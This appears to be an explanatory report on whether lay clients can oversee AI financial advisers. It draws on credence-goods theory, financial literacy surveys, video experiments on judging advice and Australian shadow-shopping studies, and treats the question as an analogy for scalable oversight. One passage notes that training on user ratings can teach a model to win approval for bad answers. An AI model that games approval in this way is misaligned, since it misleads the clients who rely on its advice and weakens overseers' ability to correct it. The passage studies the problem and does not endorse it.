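# Can lay users oversee AI advisers whose advice they cannot evaluate?

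## What overseeing an adviser requires of a client

Millions of people now ask AI systems what to do with their money, and many of them know too little about finance to check the answer. Household finance economists studied this problem long before chatbots existed, because clients of human advisers also have to decide whether to follow advice they could not have produced themselves. AI safety researchers study it because they want people to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do.

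Suppose a saver with $10,000 to invest for thirty years asks an AI adviser which index fund to buy. An index fund is a fund that copies a published list of shares. The adviser's answer is fluent, explains diversification correctly, and recommends a fund that charges 0.55% a year. A nearly identical fund that tracks the same index charges 0.05%. If the index returns 6% a year, the cheaper fund grows to about $56,600 and the more expensive one to about $49,100. The saver ends up about $7,500 worse off and will probably never find out, because the money has still grown almost fivefold.

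Overseeing this adviser could mean four things. The saver could notice that the recommendation is poor, or refuse it. The saver could also get the adviser to stop recommending the expensive fund, either to them or to later clients. Finally, the saver could penalize the adviser by complaining, suing or switching to another adviser.

Overseeing an adviser requires a client both to notice bad advice and to refuse it, and people often do one without the other. Someone who distrusts machines in general may refuse all advice without noticing anything wrong with it, and so reject good advice along with bad. Someone else may notice that a fee looks high but buy anyway because they can't think of a better option. Even a client who both notices and refuses bad advice protects only themselves, not other clients.

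*AI Consumer Research* gives some idea of how well clients oversee AI advice. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates retail finance in the UK, commissioned this survey of 5,026 adults in April 2026. Among people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, reported comparing its advice with other sources. Between 14% and 25% followed the suggestion, and at most 6% ignored it. These figures are self-reported, and comparing sources doesn't mean that clients notice bad advice, since a saver who looks up an expensive fund on its provider's website will find a respectable fund.

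The same survey has more worrying results on holding advisers accountable for bad advice. Only 40% of adults knew that no formal complaint route exists when investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot goes wrong. People who already use AI for personal finance were about twice as likely as the whole sample to pick at least one protection that they do not have (41% against 21%).

### Advice as a credence good

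In economic theory, a client who relies on an adviser's expertise is the "principal" and the adviser is the "agent". The relationship is awkward because the client is buying a "credence good", a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such services with purchases that are easier to judge. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before paying, and can judge wine once they drink it. But after a car repair, the owner knows that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a ten-minute fix.

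Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) argue in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that clients can be harmed in three ways because they don't know which quality of service they need. In undertreatment, the client needs an elaborate service but gets a simple one. In overtreatment, the client gets the elaborate service when the simple one would have worked as well. In overcharging, the client needs and gets the simple service but pays for the elaborate one.

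Financial advice can fail in all of these ways. The expensive index fund is closest to overcharging, since the saver wanted a plain tracker and got one. Selling that saver a complicated managed product would be overtreatment. Advising the saver to leave money in a savings account for thirty years would be undertreatment, which may be the hardest to notice because the loss is growth that never happened.

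Whether something is a credence good also depends on who is buying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite Swiss research on seven major surgical operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than physicians and their families were. People who could diagnose themselves apparently had less surgery. In the index fund case, a client needs to know only that two funds copying the same index hold much the same shares, so the fee is nearly the only thing left to compare. Fund companies publish their fees and checking them takes thirty seconds, but only a client who knows this fact has a reason to look.

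Markets can sometimes keep experts honest even when their clients are not experts. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have an incentive to commit to prices that make honesty profitable, provided a few conditions hold. One is that clients can verify which service they received, or that a liability rule protects them from an inadequate one. A saver can verify which fund they own, but most of the FCA's respondents had not understood liability.

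The theory fits AI advisers imperfectly, though. It assumes an expert who knows what the client needs and profits from hiding it, but a chatbot that earns no commission may recommend the expensive fund by mistake. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in experts' ability and effort because they considered these problems less specific to credence goods. With chatbots, incompetence seems at least as worrying as fraud. The theory is therefore better at explaining why bad advice persists than why a chatbot would give it.

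### What clients know

If noticing depends on knowledge, the obvious thing to ask is how much of it clients have. Financial literacy, as Lusardi and Mitchell (2023), in *The Importance of Financial Literacy*, define it, is the knowledge of basic financial concepts and the ability to use them in decisions. Their standard test, the "Big Three", dates from 2004 and has since gone into dozens of surveys around the world. It asks:

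- whether $100 left for five years at 2% interest grows to more than $102, exactly $102 or less
- whether money earning 1% while prices rise by 2% will buy more, the same or less after a year
- whether a single company's stock is usually a safer investment than a stock mutual fund

Respondents may say that they do not know, and none of the questions needs real arithmetic.

There is no agreed pass mark. Lusardi and Mitchell found that 43% of Americans got all three questions right in 2019, based on a large survey of household wealth. Stanford IFDM, a research group on financial decision-making, puts the figure at 29% for 2021, using a different survey. Knowledge does not fall that fast, so most of the gap probably comes from how the two surveys find and question people. Scores were similarly low on a longer quiz in 2024, when the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body, asked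 more than 25,500 adults seven questions and 27% got at least five right. Results are also low outside the United States. Lønne's *Money Skills* reports that in the OECD's 2023 survey of 39 countries and economies, an average of 34% of adults reached the minimum target score, which covers habits and attitudes as well as knowledge. Only 26% compared financial products across providers.

The most recent figures come from *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America* (Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 3,602 American adults in January 2026. On average, they answered 47% of 28 questions correctly. A quarter answered seven or fewer correctly, up from a fifth in 2017.

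One item in that survey comes close to testing oversight. Respondents had to identify the inappropriate recommendation among three: a fund of small start-ups for a 75-year-old retiree, a stock index fund for a 30-year-old saving for retirement, or a bond fund for part of a 60-year-old's retirement savings. The start-up fund is the inappropriate one, and 46% picked it. Another 16% chose wrongly, and 36% said they did not know. That last figure is somewhat reassuring, because people who realise they cannot judge a recommendation can ask someone else. But the item is easier than overseeing a real adviser, because respondents knew that one recommendation was bad, which no adviser tells a client, and the bad one was obvious. A separate measurement of how often clients catch poor advice without such a warning gives a less favourable result.

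None of the Big Three questions covers fees, so our saver could answer all of them correctly and still buy the expensive fund. A literacy score is therefore best treated as a rough proxy for the knowledge a particular piece of advice requires.

### Robo-advisers and chatbots

"AI adviser" covers two different products. A robo-adviser is software that builds and manages an investment portfolio by fixed rules, starting from the client's answers to a questionnaire. A chatbot adviser is a large language model that gives advice in free conversation. The fixed rules matter for oversight because two clients who give the same answers on the same day get the same portfolio, so an expert who checks the rules once has checked the advice for everybody.

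A chatbot's advice depends on how the client writes. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, fed these to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated the results of following the answers for a lifetime. The advice was mostly sound. It would move most people towards diversified funds and bigger savings buffers, and would gradually reduce their share holdings after 45. Its faults were subtle, such as favouring round-number rules and failing to rebalance portfolios as markets moved.

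The advice also differed from client to client. Simulated wealth at age 60 was around 5% higher when the requests came from people with high literacy scores rather than low ones. The model gave men a higher share of diversified stock funds than women, and about a third of that gap remained when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical requests. A client sees only one answer, so they cannot tell what answer a better-worded question or a different stated gender would have produced.

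Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way vary widely. Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys from 2025 in which around half of American and British adults reported using language models for financial guidance. Yakoboski and colleagues found that 19% had ever asked an AI tool about personal finance, and 4% used one at least monthly to help manage their money. The FCA found that 16% currently use AI for at least one financial task. Part of the difference must come from what counts as "guidance". The lower numbers seem more reliable, at least for early 2026, since the American survey used a nationally representative panel and its questions spelled out what they covered. However, use is more common where the stakes are higher. In the UK, about a third of people shopping for pensions or investments had used AI to help, as had nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice.

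Robo-advisers have spread much more slowly than chatbots, as Choukhmane and colleagues note, and neither of the 2026 surveys counts their users separately.

In the United States, people who are better equipped to check a chatbot's financial advice are currently more likely to ask for it. Yakoboski and colleagues found that 26% of the most financially literate adults had tried AI for a money question, against 14% of the least literate. This gap may not last. When the FCA described an AI that reviews a client's finances and recommends what to do, 37% of people with poor financial literacy said they would use it, almost exactly the UK average.

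### The client as judge and as rater

AI researchers call methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them at a task "scalable oversight". *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes the usual framing, in which a weaker but trusted judge wants useful work from a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust yet. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before the judge. A lay user can have either of two roles in this framing.

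The more familiar role is deciding whether to act on a recommendation. Recchia and colleagues insist on comparing any oversight method with plain deference, meaning that the client follows the adviser without judging at all. This is a harder test than it sounds. Suppose a share *b* of recommendations are bad. The client recognises a fraction *D* of the bad ones (the detection rate) and wrongly rejects a fraction *F* of the good ones (the false rejection rate). Judging then saves the client from *bD* of the recommendations and costs them (1 − *b*)*F*, so it beats deference only if

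*D* / *F* > (1 − *b*) / *b*.

If one recommendation in ten is bad, the client must be more than nine times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. A client who rejects half of the bad recommendations must therefore reject fewer than one in eighteen of the good ones. If one recommendation in a hundred is bad, the ratio must exceed 99, so the requirement gets stricter as advisers improve.

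This calculation treats both mistakes as equally harmful and optimistically assumes that a client who refuses bad advice then does something sensible. It can also be too strict, because even clumsy judging may be worthwhile when bad advice would be ruinous and good advice only mildly useful.

The client's other role is to rate answers. Developers can collect these ratings and train later models on them, so a client who clicks a thumbs-up is taking part in correction, the third of the four acts, perhaps without realising it. A mistaken rating therefore affects other clients too. Careless errors should largely cancel out over many raters, but errors that most raters share will not, and training can teach a model to win approval for bad answers. Timing makes the problem worse, because our saver would rate the index fund answer within a minute of reading it, three decades before the fees had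 added up.

### How far finance carries over

Finance suits this inquiry because somebody usually knows the answer. If two funds track the same index equally well, for example, the cheaper one is better. Many questions are less clear, such as how much risk a particular family should take, but experts can still grade the advice against an explicit standard, as Choukhmane and colleagues did with the economic theory of saving over a lifetime. There are also decades of records of clients with their own money at stake. Research on human advisers has already documented high fees, conflicts of interest and misconduct, so we don't have to assume that the human advice we compare AI with is good.

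The analogy is also weaker because a human adviser typically has a licence to lose, a face that the client can read (or misread), and legal liability for bad advice. A general-purpose chatbot has none of these, so findings about trust in human advisers may not transfer to it, and neither may the remedies. Finance is also an easier case, because an expert can tell the saver that the fund is too expensive, whereas scalable oversight is ultimately meant for tasks on which no human expert could grade the answer. If lay clients do badly with financial advice, that is a bad sign for the harder tasks, but doing well would be much weaker evidence that they could oversee those tasks too.

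The chatbot's client does have the advantage of being able to ask as many questions as they like, whereas a human adviser charges for time and can run out of patience. Our saver could ask whether a cheaper fund tracks the same index, and would quite likely get the right answer, but would have to think of asking. Choukhmane and colleagues replaced ordinary people's requests with one of their own, which set out the person's finances in detail and explicitly asked for life-cycle planning. The model then relied less on rules of thumb and smoothed spending better over a lifetime. It could give better advice, but the client had to know enough to request it.

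## How well people tell good financial advice from bad

Account records show which products clients bought, but not whether they noticed anything wrong with the advice they followed. To find that out, researchers have to write good and bad advice themselves and see which advice people follow. A team of Australian and American researchers did this twice, with actors playing the advisers. Their data can also be used to work out when a client would do better not to judge the advice at all.

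### The video experiments

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed 1,274 Australian adults videos of two financial advisers, side by side on a screen. Both advisers discussed the same problem and then gave opposite recommendations, one right and one wrong. Participants could replay the videos as often as they liked before saying whose advice they would be more likely to follow. They did this for four problems, always with the same two advisers:

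- a person with a large credit card debt inherits some money, and should pay off the debt instead of putting the money in a savings account
- a person with three retirement accounts, each charging a fixed fee, should merge them
- a person investing retirement savings in shares should spread the money over many companies and industries instead of buying into one big company
- a person choosing a share index fund should take the one with the lowest fees

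The researchers needed problems with one right answer for everybody, which were hard to find because sound advice usually depends on the client's circumstances. They also tried to make good and bad advice differ only in the recommendation. The actors playing the advisers wore similar clothes, sat in the same generic office and repeated their takes until they delivered every script word for word. Participants were randomly assigned to one of 256 versions of the experiment, which varied the order of the topics, the advisers' age, sex and credentials, and which adviser gave the good advice on each topic. They received about A$4 for finishing the survey, plus an entry in a draw for A$50 for each correct choice.

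The fee scripts match the saver's problem with the two index funds. Both advisers began by explaining that every share index fund aims to match the market and that the funds are "an almost identical product". One adviser concluded that the client should buy the cheapest. The other said that some fund managers have better reputations, that "you get what you pay for", and that the client should avoid funds with low fees. Although both advisers gave the client the fact that settles the question, about a third of participants still chose the wrong adviser. The bad script probably succeeds because "you get what you pay for" is a reasonably good rule for other purchases, such as shoes or a plumber's work.

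Overall, participants chose the good advice 83% of the time. They did best on card debt (93%) and merging accounts (90%), less well on diversification (81%) and worst on fund fees (68%). Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*) ran a second version with 2,003 Australians in December 2014. Those participants chose the good advice 79% of the time overall, with 88% for card debt, 86% for merging accounts, 79% for diversification and 64% for fund fees.

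Guessing alone would score 50%, so these scores overstate how many clients knew which advice was right. If every client either knew the answer or guessed, the 64% score on fees implies that 28% knew and half of the other 72% guessed correctly. The same calculation implies that 58% knew the answer on diversification, 72% on merging accounts and 76% on card debt.

Agnew and colleagues reached similar numbers with a more elaborate model, in which each topic is either "clear" or "ambiguous" to a given client. Clients pick the good advice about 99% of the time when they find the topic clear, and otherwise follow whichever adviser they have come to think better of. The researchers inferred which topics were clear to each person from that person's choices and the rest of the questionnaire, rather than by asking directly. By this estimate, only 18.2% of participants found all four topics clear, and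 3.8% found none clear. The largest group, 21.9%, found every topic clear except fund fees. Adding up the groups gives about 35% who found the fee advice clear, compared with about 80% for card debt.

Real clients could do better or worse than the participants did. Some participants paid little attention (11% failed the first of two attention checks in the first experiment), and none had their own savings at stake. A client with real money to invest might sleep on the decision or ask a relative. On the other hand, the participants were better educated than the Australian population, and the researchers had picked topics on which most people in a trial run could tell good advice from bad. Participants also heard the right answer every time, from somebody sitting next to the person giving the wrong one. Few real clients get that much help, so the experiments probably overstate how well clients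 can tell good advice from bad.

The topics are also hard to compare because each had only one bad script, and some bad scripts were more plausible than others. The bad advice on merging accounts was to keep three accounts so as to be "diversified", which misapplies a real financial term. The bad advice on card debt was simply to ignore the debt for now. A better-written case for ignoring card debt might have fooled many more people, so the 88% reflects that particular script as much as the topic.

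### Judging one adviser at a time

Most clients hear from one adviser and have to decide whether the advice is good. The trial run before the first experiment came closer to this situation. Agnew and colleagues gave 240 people from the same online panel the four problems and asked them to label each piece of advice good or bad. Everyone saw both the good and the bad advice on each topic, in varying order, so they judged only the first piece without a comparison. Of those who saw the bad fee advice first, 62% recognised it as bad. Of those who saw the good fee advice first, 33% wrongly called it bad. On card debt, the figures were 80% and 8%.

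These are the detection rate *D* and the false rejection rate *F*. Neither means much alone, since a client who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Psychologists combine them in a measure called sensitivity, or *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1.

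The formula is based on a model in which every recommendation arouses some suspicion. The amount varies along one bell curve for good advice and another for bad advice. Bad advice arouses more suspicion on average, but the curves overlap. The client refuses whenever suspicion passes some personal limit. A wary client has a low limit and so refuses more of both bad and good advice, which raises both *D* and *F*. Subtracting one *z* from the other cancels out the limit, leaving only the distance between the two curves. At a *d′* of 0, the client can't tell good advice from bad. At a *d′* of 3, a client who sets the limit halfway between the curves makes a mistake about 7% of the time.

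Agnew and colleagues did not calculate *d′*, so the values below are calculated from their percentages. For fund fees, *z*(62%) is 0.31 and *z*(33%) is −0.44, so *d′* is about 0.7. For card debt, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(8%) is −1.41, so *d′* is about 2.2.

We can test these numbers against the video experiments. A client choosing between two advisers picks the one who arouses less suspicion. The difference between two independent amounts of suspicion varies √2 times as much as either amount, so the client should choose correctly with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ converts a distance back into a percentage. The table compares this prediction with what people did.

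| Topic | Bad advice recognised (*D*) | Good advice rejected (*F*) | *d′* | Predicted correct choices | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card debt | 80% | 8% | 2.2 | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Merging accounts | 69% | 6% | 2.1 | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| Diversification | 63% | 20% | 1.2 | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Fund fees | 62% | 33% | 0.7 | 70% | 68% | 64% |

The predictions are within three points of the first experiment's results on every topic, which is surprisingly close given that different people did a different task. They are up to seven points too high for the second experiment, possibly because of its design. In a quarter of the versions of the first experiment, one of the two advisers was right about everything, so a client who took an early liking to that adviser would be led to the right answers. In the second experiment, each adviser was right exactly twice,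 so favouring one did not help.

The trial run was small, so the ranking of the topics is more reliable than the exact values. If about half of the 240 people saw each order, sampling error alone could put *d′* anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1 for fees and from about 1.8 to 2.7 for card debt. The calculation also pools answers from different people, some of whom surely understood index funds well while others had never heard of them, so 0.7 describes the group and may not describe any individual in it.

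The table also shows that people accept bad advice more often than they reject good advice. On merging accounts, they rejected 6% of the good advice but accepted 31% of the bad. Even on card debt, where the bad advice has little merit, a fifth of those who saw the bad advice first thought it was good.

### When refusing advice beats following it

A client who can refuse an adviser's recommendation has a veto. Following a bad recommendation is often more or less harmful than refusing a good one, but the simple rule for when judging beats deference treats the two mistakes as equally harmful. Let *p* be the adviser's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are good. Let *B* be what a client gains by refusing a bad recommendation instead of following it, and *C* what a client loses by refusing a good one.

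With these stakes included, the veto helps only if

(1 − *p*) *D B* > *p F C*.

When the stakes are equal, *B* and *C* cancel and the condition becomes *p* < *D* / (*D* + *F*). With the rates from the trial run, a veto on fund fees helps only if the adviser is right less than about 65% of the time. If the adviser is right more often than that, someone who judges fee advice as well as the people in the trial run would do better to follow it every time. The limit is about 76% for diversification, 91% for card debt and 92% for merging accounts.

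Suppose that 95 in 100 recommendations are good. On fund fees, the client would refuse about three of the five bad ones and about 31 of the 95 good ones. To break even, the benefit of refusing a bad recommendation (*B*) would have to be about ten times the loss from refusing a good one (*C*). On card debt, the client would refuse four bad recommendations and about eight good ones, so *B* would need to be only about twice *C*.

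Such lopsided stakes aren't realistic for the saver choosing between two index funds. Refusing the expensive fund gains about $7,500 over thirty years if the saver then buys the cheap one, and refusing the cheap fund in favour of the expensive one loses the same amount. The stakes are equal, so 65% is the relevant limit. If the saver instead refuses the expensive fund and leaves the $10,000 in a savings account at 2% interest, it grows to about $18,100, far less than the $49,100 from the expensive fund. *B* is then negative, and the saver would be better off following the bad advice. Diversification is a better case for the veto, because a single company can go bankrupt and wipe out a client's retirement savings. When the adviser is 95% accurate, the veto needs a ratio of roughly six on that topic, and losing everything may well be more than six times as bad as missing one good recommendation.

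Half of the advice in the trial run was bad, but a client who knows that an adviser is nearly always right should be more reluctant to refuse. How much this adjustment helps depends on the client's sensitivity. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time and the stakes are equal. With the card debt *d′* of 2.2 and the best limit, the client would refuse about 43% of the bad recommendations and fewer than 1% of the good ones. In 1,000 recommendations, this would prevent about 21 mistakes and cause about seven, so the veto would be worth having, even though the rates observed in the trial run would have made it harmful. With the fee *d′* of 0.7, the best limit is so high that the client would refuse fewer than one bad recommendation in 5,000 and so would almost always defer to the adviser.

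Even on card debt, clients can make this adjustment only if they know roughly how accurate the adviser is. They rarely do, and people who can't judge single recommendations will have trouble judging a track record made up of them. The rule also assumes that accuracy is fixed, but a salesperson on commission who learned that clients never refuse anything would have a strong incentive to become less accurate. The case for deference is therefore strongest when someone else monitors the adviser.

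A saver who feels vaguely uneasy about the advice can also look up the fees of two funds instead of refusing the advice outright. A false alarm then wastes only some time, say $50 worth. The $7,500 loss lies thirty years ahead and is worth about $1,300 today at the same 6% return. Using the fee rates from the trial run, checking is worthwhile as long as the adviser is right less than about 98% of the time. This assumes that the saver will understand what the fees mean after looking them up, which over a third of the people in the trial run might not.

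### Who notices bad advice

The second video experiment tested whether financial literacy helps. Agnew and colleagues gave participants four questions on financial literacy (interest, inflation and diversification), three on numeracy (fractions, percentages and probabilities), and four on the financial products the advisers would discuss. People who scored above the median on any one of these tests were more likely to find a topic clear. Literacy and numeracy had effects of about the same size, and product knowledge had a somewhat smaller effect.

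But the topic mattered more than the client's test scores. In the researchers' model, switching the topic from fund fees to card debt raised a client's odds of finding it clear by more than scoring high instead of low on all three tests did.

An earlier analysis of the first experiment found a weaker effect of literacy. In seminar slides, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2013) looked only at each person's first choice, before either adviser had built up a reputation. High numeracy made a correct choice 6 percentage points more likely, high product knowledge 4 points and high financial literacy 2 points. An early draft of *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* adds that only the numeracy effect was statistically significant. This analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of literacy, because it used one choice from each of 1,274 people, whereas the later model used four choices from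 almost everyone in a larger sample. It did detect a large effect of topic, with people 34 points less likely to choose correctly on fund fees than on card debt.

People who reported sound past decisions about debts, fees, accounts and diversification were 14 points more likely to pick the good advice in their first choice. *First Impressions Matter*, the published version of the study, also concludes that clients benefit from their own past experience. Owning the products does not seem to be enough. In the second experiment, people who held more of the four products (a credit card, shares, an index fund and a retirement account) were not reliably better at judging advice about them. The past decisions are self-reported, and part of the 14-point difference may arise because people who already know the right answer both act on it and recognise it when an adviser gives it.

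Older people did better too. In the second experiment, being 40 or over was associated with a larger improvement in clarity than a high score on any of the three tests was, and women found topics clear slightly more often than men did. Both findings are a little unexpected, but a very different kind of test gave similar results.

Mario Kienzler, Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög of Linköping University developed a test of how well people detect "financial bullshit", meaning statements about money that sound impressive but mean nothing. They asked just over 1,000 people to judge how meaningful each sentence was in a mix of nonsense and quotations from winners of the Nobel Prize in economics (Linköping University, 2022). Young men with high incomes who overestimated their financial expertise were the most easily taken in. Older women with lower incomes who did not overestimate their expertise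 were the best at recognizing the nonsense. Education made no difference, according to Big Think.

Recognising a meaningless sentence is a different skill from recognising a bad recommendation. The fee script that fooled a third of Agnew's participants was meaningful but wrong. Still, bad advice often uses impressive language, and someone who mistakes that language for expertise has less reason to examine the advice. The finding on overconfidence is the most useful, because literacy tests measure what people know, but a client's willingness to check advice also depends on what they think they know.

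### Literate clients follow poor advice too

Sprenger (2016), in *Financial Literacy*, ran a laboratory experiment that measured how much people think they know about finance separately from how much they do know, and asking for advice separately from following it. The 66 students, at the Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, rated their own financial knowledge and took a five-question literacy test. They then solved five problems, such as choosing the best bank account or credit card for someone with a given list of priorities. They earned €3 for choosing the right product and nothing for the worst one, and could pay €0.20 for an explanation of a financial term.

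Thirty-seven of the students could also buy advice. For €0.80, they could see which product an earlier participant with a perfect literacy score had recommended. For €0.40, they could see a recommendation from someone whose only credential was rating their own knowledge as very high. Both kinds of advice were instructions to choose a certain product, without reasons.

Students with higher literacy scores bought less advice and waited longer before buying it. On average they had about 206 of their 600 seconds left when they bought, compared with about 407 for students with low scores. But students followed the advice 26 of the 27 times they bought it, regardless of their literacy scores or whether the advice was good or mediocre. On one problem, the supposed expert recommended borrowing on a credit card when a better option was available, and buyers followed this advice as readily as the best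 advice.

Sprenger concludes that financial literacy does not protect people from following advice, and suggests that they may feel obliged to use advice they have paid for. But 27 purchases by a few dozen students are too few to rule out a moderate effect of literacy. No one received terrible advice either, since even the credit card met the most important of the stated priorities.

Another possibility is that the literate students who bought advice were right to follow it. Most of those who could solve a problem presumably solved it and bought nothing. Those who paid for advice were stuck, and a student who is stuck has a low *d′* for that problem whatever their test score. The advice came from someone with a perfect score and no incentive to mislead them. The only student who refused it chose a worse product and earned less.

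The form of the advice probably mattered too. Agnew's advisers gave reasons, and a client who knows something about index funds can notice that "you get what you pay for" doesn't apply to two almost identical funds. Sprenger's students got just a product name, which they could check only by solving the problem themselves.

The other 29 students could buy explanations but not advice. Those who had rated their knowledge below their actual test result used outside information in 66% of their decisions, compared with 20% for those who had rated it too highly. All of the overconfident students had low scores, so the students who most needed the explanations often didn't think they needed them.

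## Why clients go on trusting advisers who give poor advice

In 2011 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial advice, ran a "shadow shopping" study, in which experts graded the advice that real clients received. The 64 clients, aged 50 to 69, wanted advice about retirement. They found their own advisers and, according to the Senate Standing Committee on Economics' *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2012), paid for the advice themselves. Unlike the participants in the video experiments, they had their own savings at stake.

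In ASIC's *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), at least two analysts graded each client's advice against benchmarks that ASIC had developed with a panel of industry, ombudsman and consumer representatives. ASIC rated 39% of the advice poor, 58% adequate and 3% good. But 86% of the clients considered their advice good, and 81% said they trusted it "a lot", figures that ASIC repeats in *Disclosure* (2019), its joint report with the Dutch financial regulator, AFM.

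Comparing the clients' 86% with the graders' 3% makes the clients look like worse judges than they were. The graders gave their top mark to only two of the 64 plans. Their middle grade, "adequate", covered everything from plans that just missed "good" to plans that were nearly poor, according to InvestSMART's *Shadow shoppers put planners in firing line* (2012). Adequate plans had significant weaknesses, but a client who called one "good" may have been using the word more generously than the graders did. Counting adequate plans as good raises the graders' figure to 61% and shrinks the gap from 83 percentage points to 25.

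The 25 poor plans are harder to explain away because they lacked the reasonable basis that Australian law required. The published totals imply that, if all 64 clients answered, about 55 called their advice good and nine did not. Even if all nine had poor plans, the other 16 clients with poor plans thought they were good. InvestSMART reports that only 5% of clients, or about three people, called their advice poor. So at most 12% of the clients with poor plans recognised them as poor, or 36% if we count everyone who did not call their advice good.

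In the trial run of the video experiment, more than half of the participants recognised the bad advice even on fund fees, the hardest topic. But they heard only a few sentences and were asked to label them good or bad. The clients ASIC studied received long documents from advisers they had chosen, and nobody suggested that anything might be wrong. One client had asked to reduce the risk in a retirement portfolio. The adviser recommended putting most of the money in shares and property, yet the client believed the risk had gone down.

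The sample was only 64 people, so sampling error alone could put the true share of poor advice anywhere from about 27% to 51%. But after an earlier shadow shopping survey, in 2006, ASIC had also reported that consumers could rarely detect bad advice.

Clients judged advice slightly better in an even earlier study, ASIC's *Survey on the quality of financial planning advice* (2003). In that study, 53 volunteers each approached three planners, and a panel of experts gave each of the 124 plans they received a score out of 100. Plans averaged 48 points when the volunteer rated the planner below 4.5 out of 10, and 58 when the rating was above 6.5. The volunteers' opinions were therefore somewhat related to quality, perhaps because they could compare planners. Comparing did not always help, though. One volunteer wrote, "I now have 3 plans, who can explain them to me?"

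### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

Interviews with the 2011 clients suggested that they had not properly read their written advice. They judged it by whether the adviser seemed trustworthy and seemed to ask the right questions, according to Professional Planner's *Consumers can’t tell good advice from bad* (2012).

It is fairly sensible for clients to pay attention to the questions an adviser asks. ASIC found that advisers had investigated the client's circumstances poorly in 16 cases, and 15 of those ended in poor advice. But in the other ten of the 25 poor plans, the adviser had found out enough about the client and still recommended a poor strategy, so even a client who could judge the questions perfectly would have missed those ten.

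Other cues are even less useful for judging advice. ASIC and AFM describe an investor who put money into a debenture (a loan to a company) that had no credit rating and wasn't listed on a stock exchange. She trusted the salesperson because they shared a language and cultural background and had enjoyed a long talk in Polish. The regulators also cite Dutch research in which clients' online ratings of mortgage advisers were unrelated to the ratings the same advisers got from a bank that worked with them. This is weaker evidence than the Australian grades, since a bank may care more about tidy paperwork than about whether the borrower got a good deal.

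A professional title should be a better signal than a pleasant conversation, because the adviser has to earn it. In the 2003 survey, plans from Certified Financial Planners averaged 58 points, compared with 53 for planners with neither that title nor an accountancy qualification. The panel rated 14% of the certified planners' plans poor or very poor, compared with 27% of all plans. Clients who pick a certified planner therefore improve their chances, but some will still get a poor plan.

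Clients also respond to uninformative titles. In the video experiments by Agnew and colleagues, the words "Certified Financial Planner" appeared beside one adviser's name for several seconds, but the label was no guide to who was right. In the first experiment, it still made people about 5 percentage points more likely to choose an adviser on the first topic, whether the advice was good or bad. In the second, people followed the certified adviser 52% of the time and the uncertified one 48% of the time. The gap was 2.6 points on card debt and merging accounts, and 5 points on diversification and fund fees. People seem to have relied on the label more when they found the advice harder to judge.

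These effects are too small to explain why most clients who received poor advice were satisfied. The researchers expect a real certificate to have more influence than a caption that disappears after a few seconds, but they cannot estimate the difference from their data.

People also find it hard to tell real titles from invented ones. Before the first experiment, Agnew and colleagues showed a separate group 11 titles, some real and some made up, and asked which suggested the adviser most likely to give good advice and which the one most likely to give bad advice. Each title's score was the number of "good" choices minus the number of "bad" ones. Certified Financial Planner, a real title, scored highest. Two invented titles, "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation", came next, ahead of every other real title.

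The advisers' age mattered more than the label did. On the first topic, participants tended to discount advice from the older actors, perhaps because they thought older advisers were less up to date. The researchers had expected age to suggest experience. Age did not indicate who was right either.

### How trust carries over from easy topics to hard ones

An adviser's title affects what a client thinks of them before they give any advice. The client can then learn about the adviser from the advice, but only from the parts they understand. Agnew and colleagues use a learning model by Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson to describe what clients do with the parts they don't understand.

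The client begins with a belief λ (lambda), the probability that the adviser is good. Each recommendation then strikes the client as clearly good, clearly bad or ambiguous. When advice is clear, a good adviser gives good advice with probability *s*, and a bad adviser does so with probability 1 − *s*. The number *s* is the signal strength, and it lies between ½ and 1. After one piece of clearly good advice, the new belief is

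λ′ = λ*s* / (λ*s* + (1 − λ)(1 − *s*)).

The arithmetic is easier with the odds that the adviser is good, λ / (1 − λ). Clearly good advice multiplies these odds by *s* / (1 − *s*), and clearly bad advice divides them by the same factor. Agnew and colleagues set *s* at 0.75, so the factor is 3.

A rational client ignores ambiguous advice because they can't tell whether it counts for or against the adviser. The model's other client has limited memory and cannot store a recommendation as "unclear" to revisit later. They must immediately judge it good or bad, and they remember only that judgment. With nothing else to go on, they rely on their current opinion of the adviser, taking ambiguous advice as good if λ is above ½ and as bad if it is below ½.

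Suppose a client who generally distrusts financial advisers meets one labelled as certified. Agnew and colleagues estimate that this client starts with λ = 0.785, so even distrustful people give such an adviser the benefit of the doubt. The adviser then gives clearly good advice on one topic and ambiguous advice on three more.

| After hearing | Rational client's belief | Biased client's belief |
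|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| clearly good advice | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| one ambiguous recommendation | 0.916 | 0.970 |
| two ambiguous recommendations | 0.916 | 0.990 |
| three ambiguous recommendations | 0.916 | 0.997 |

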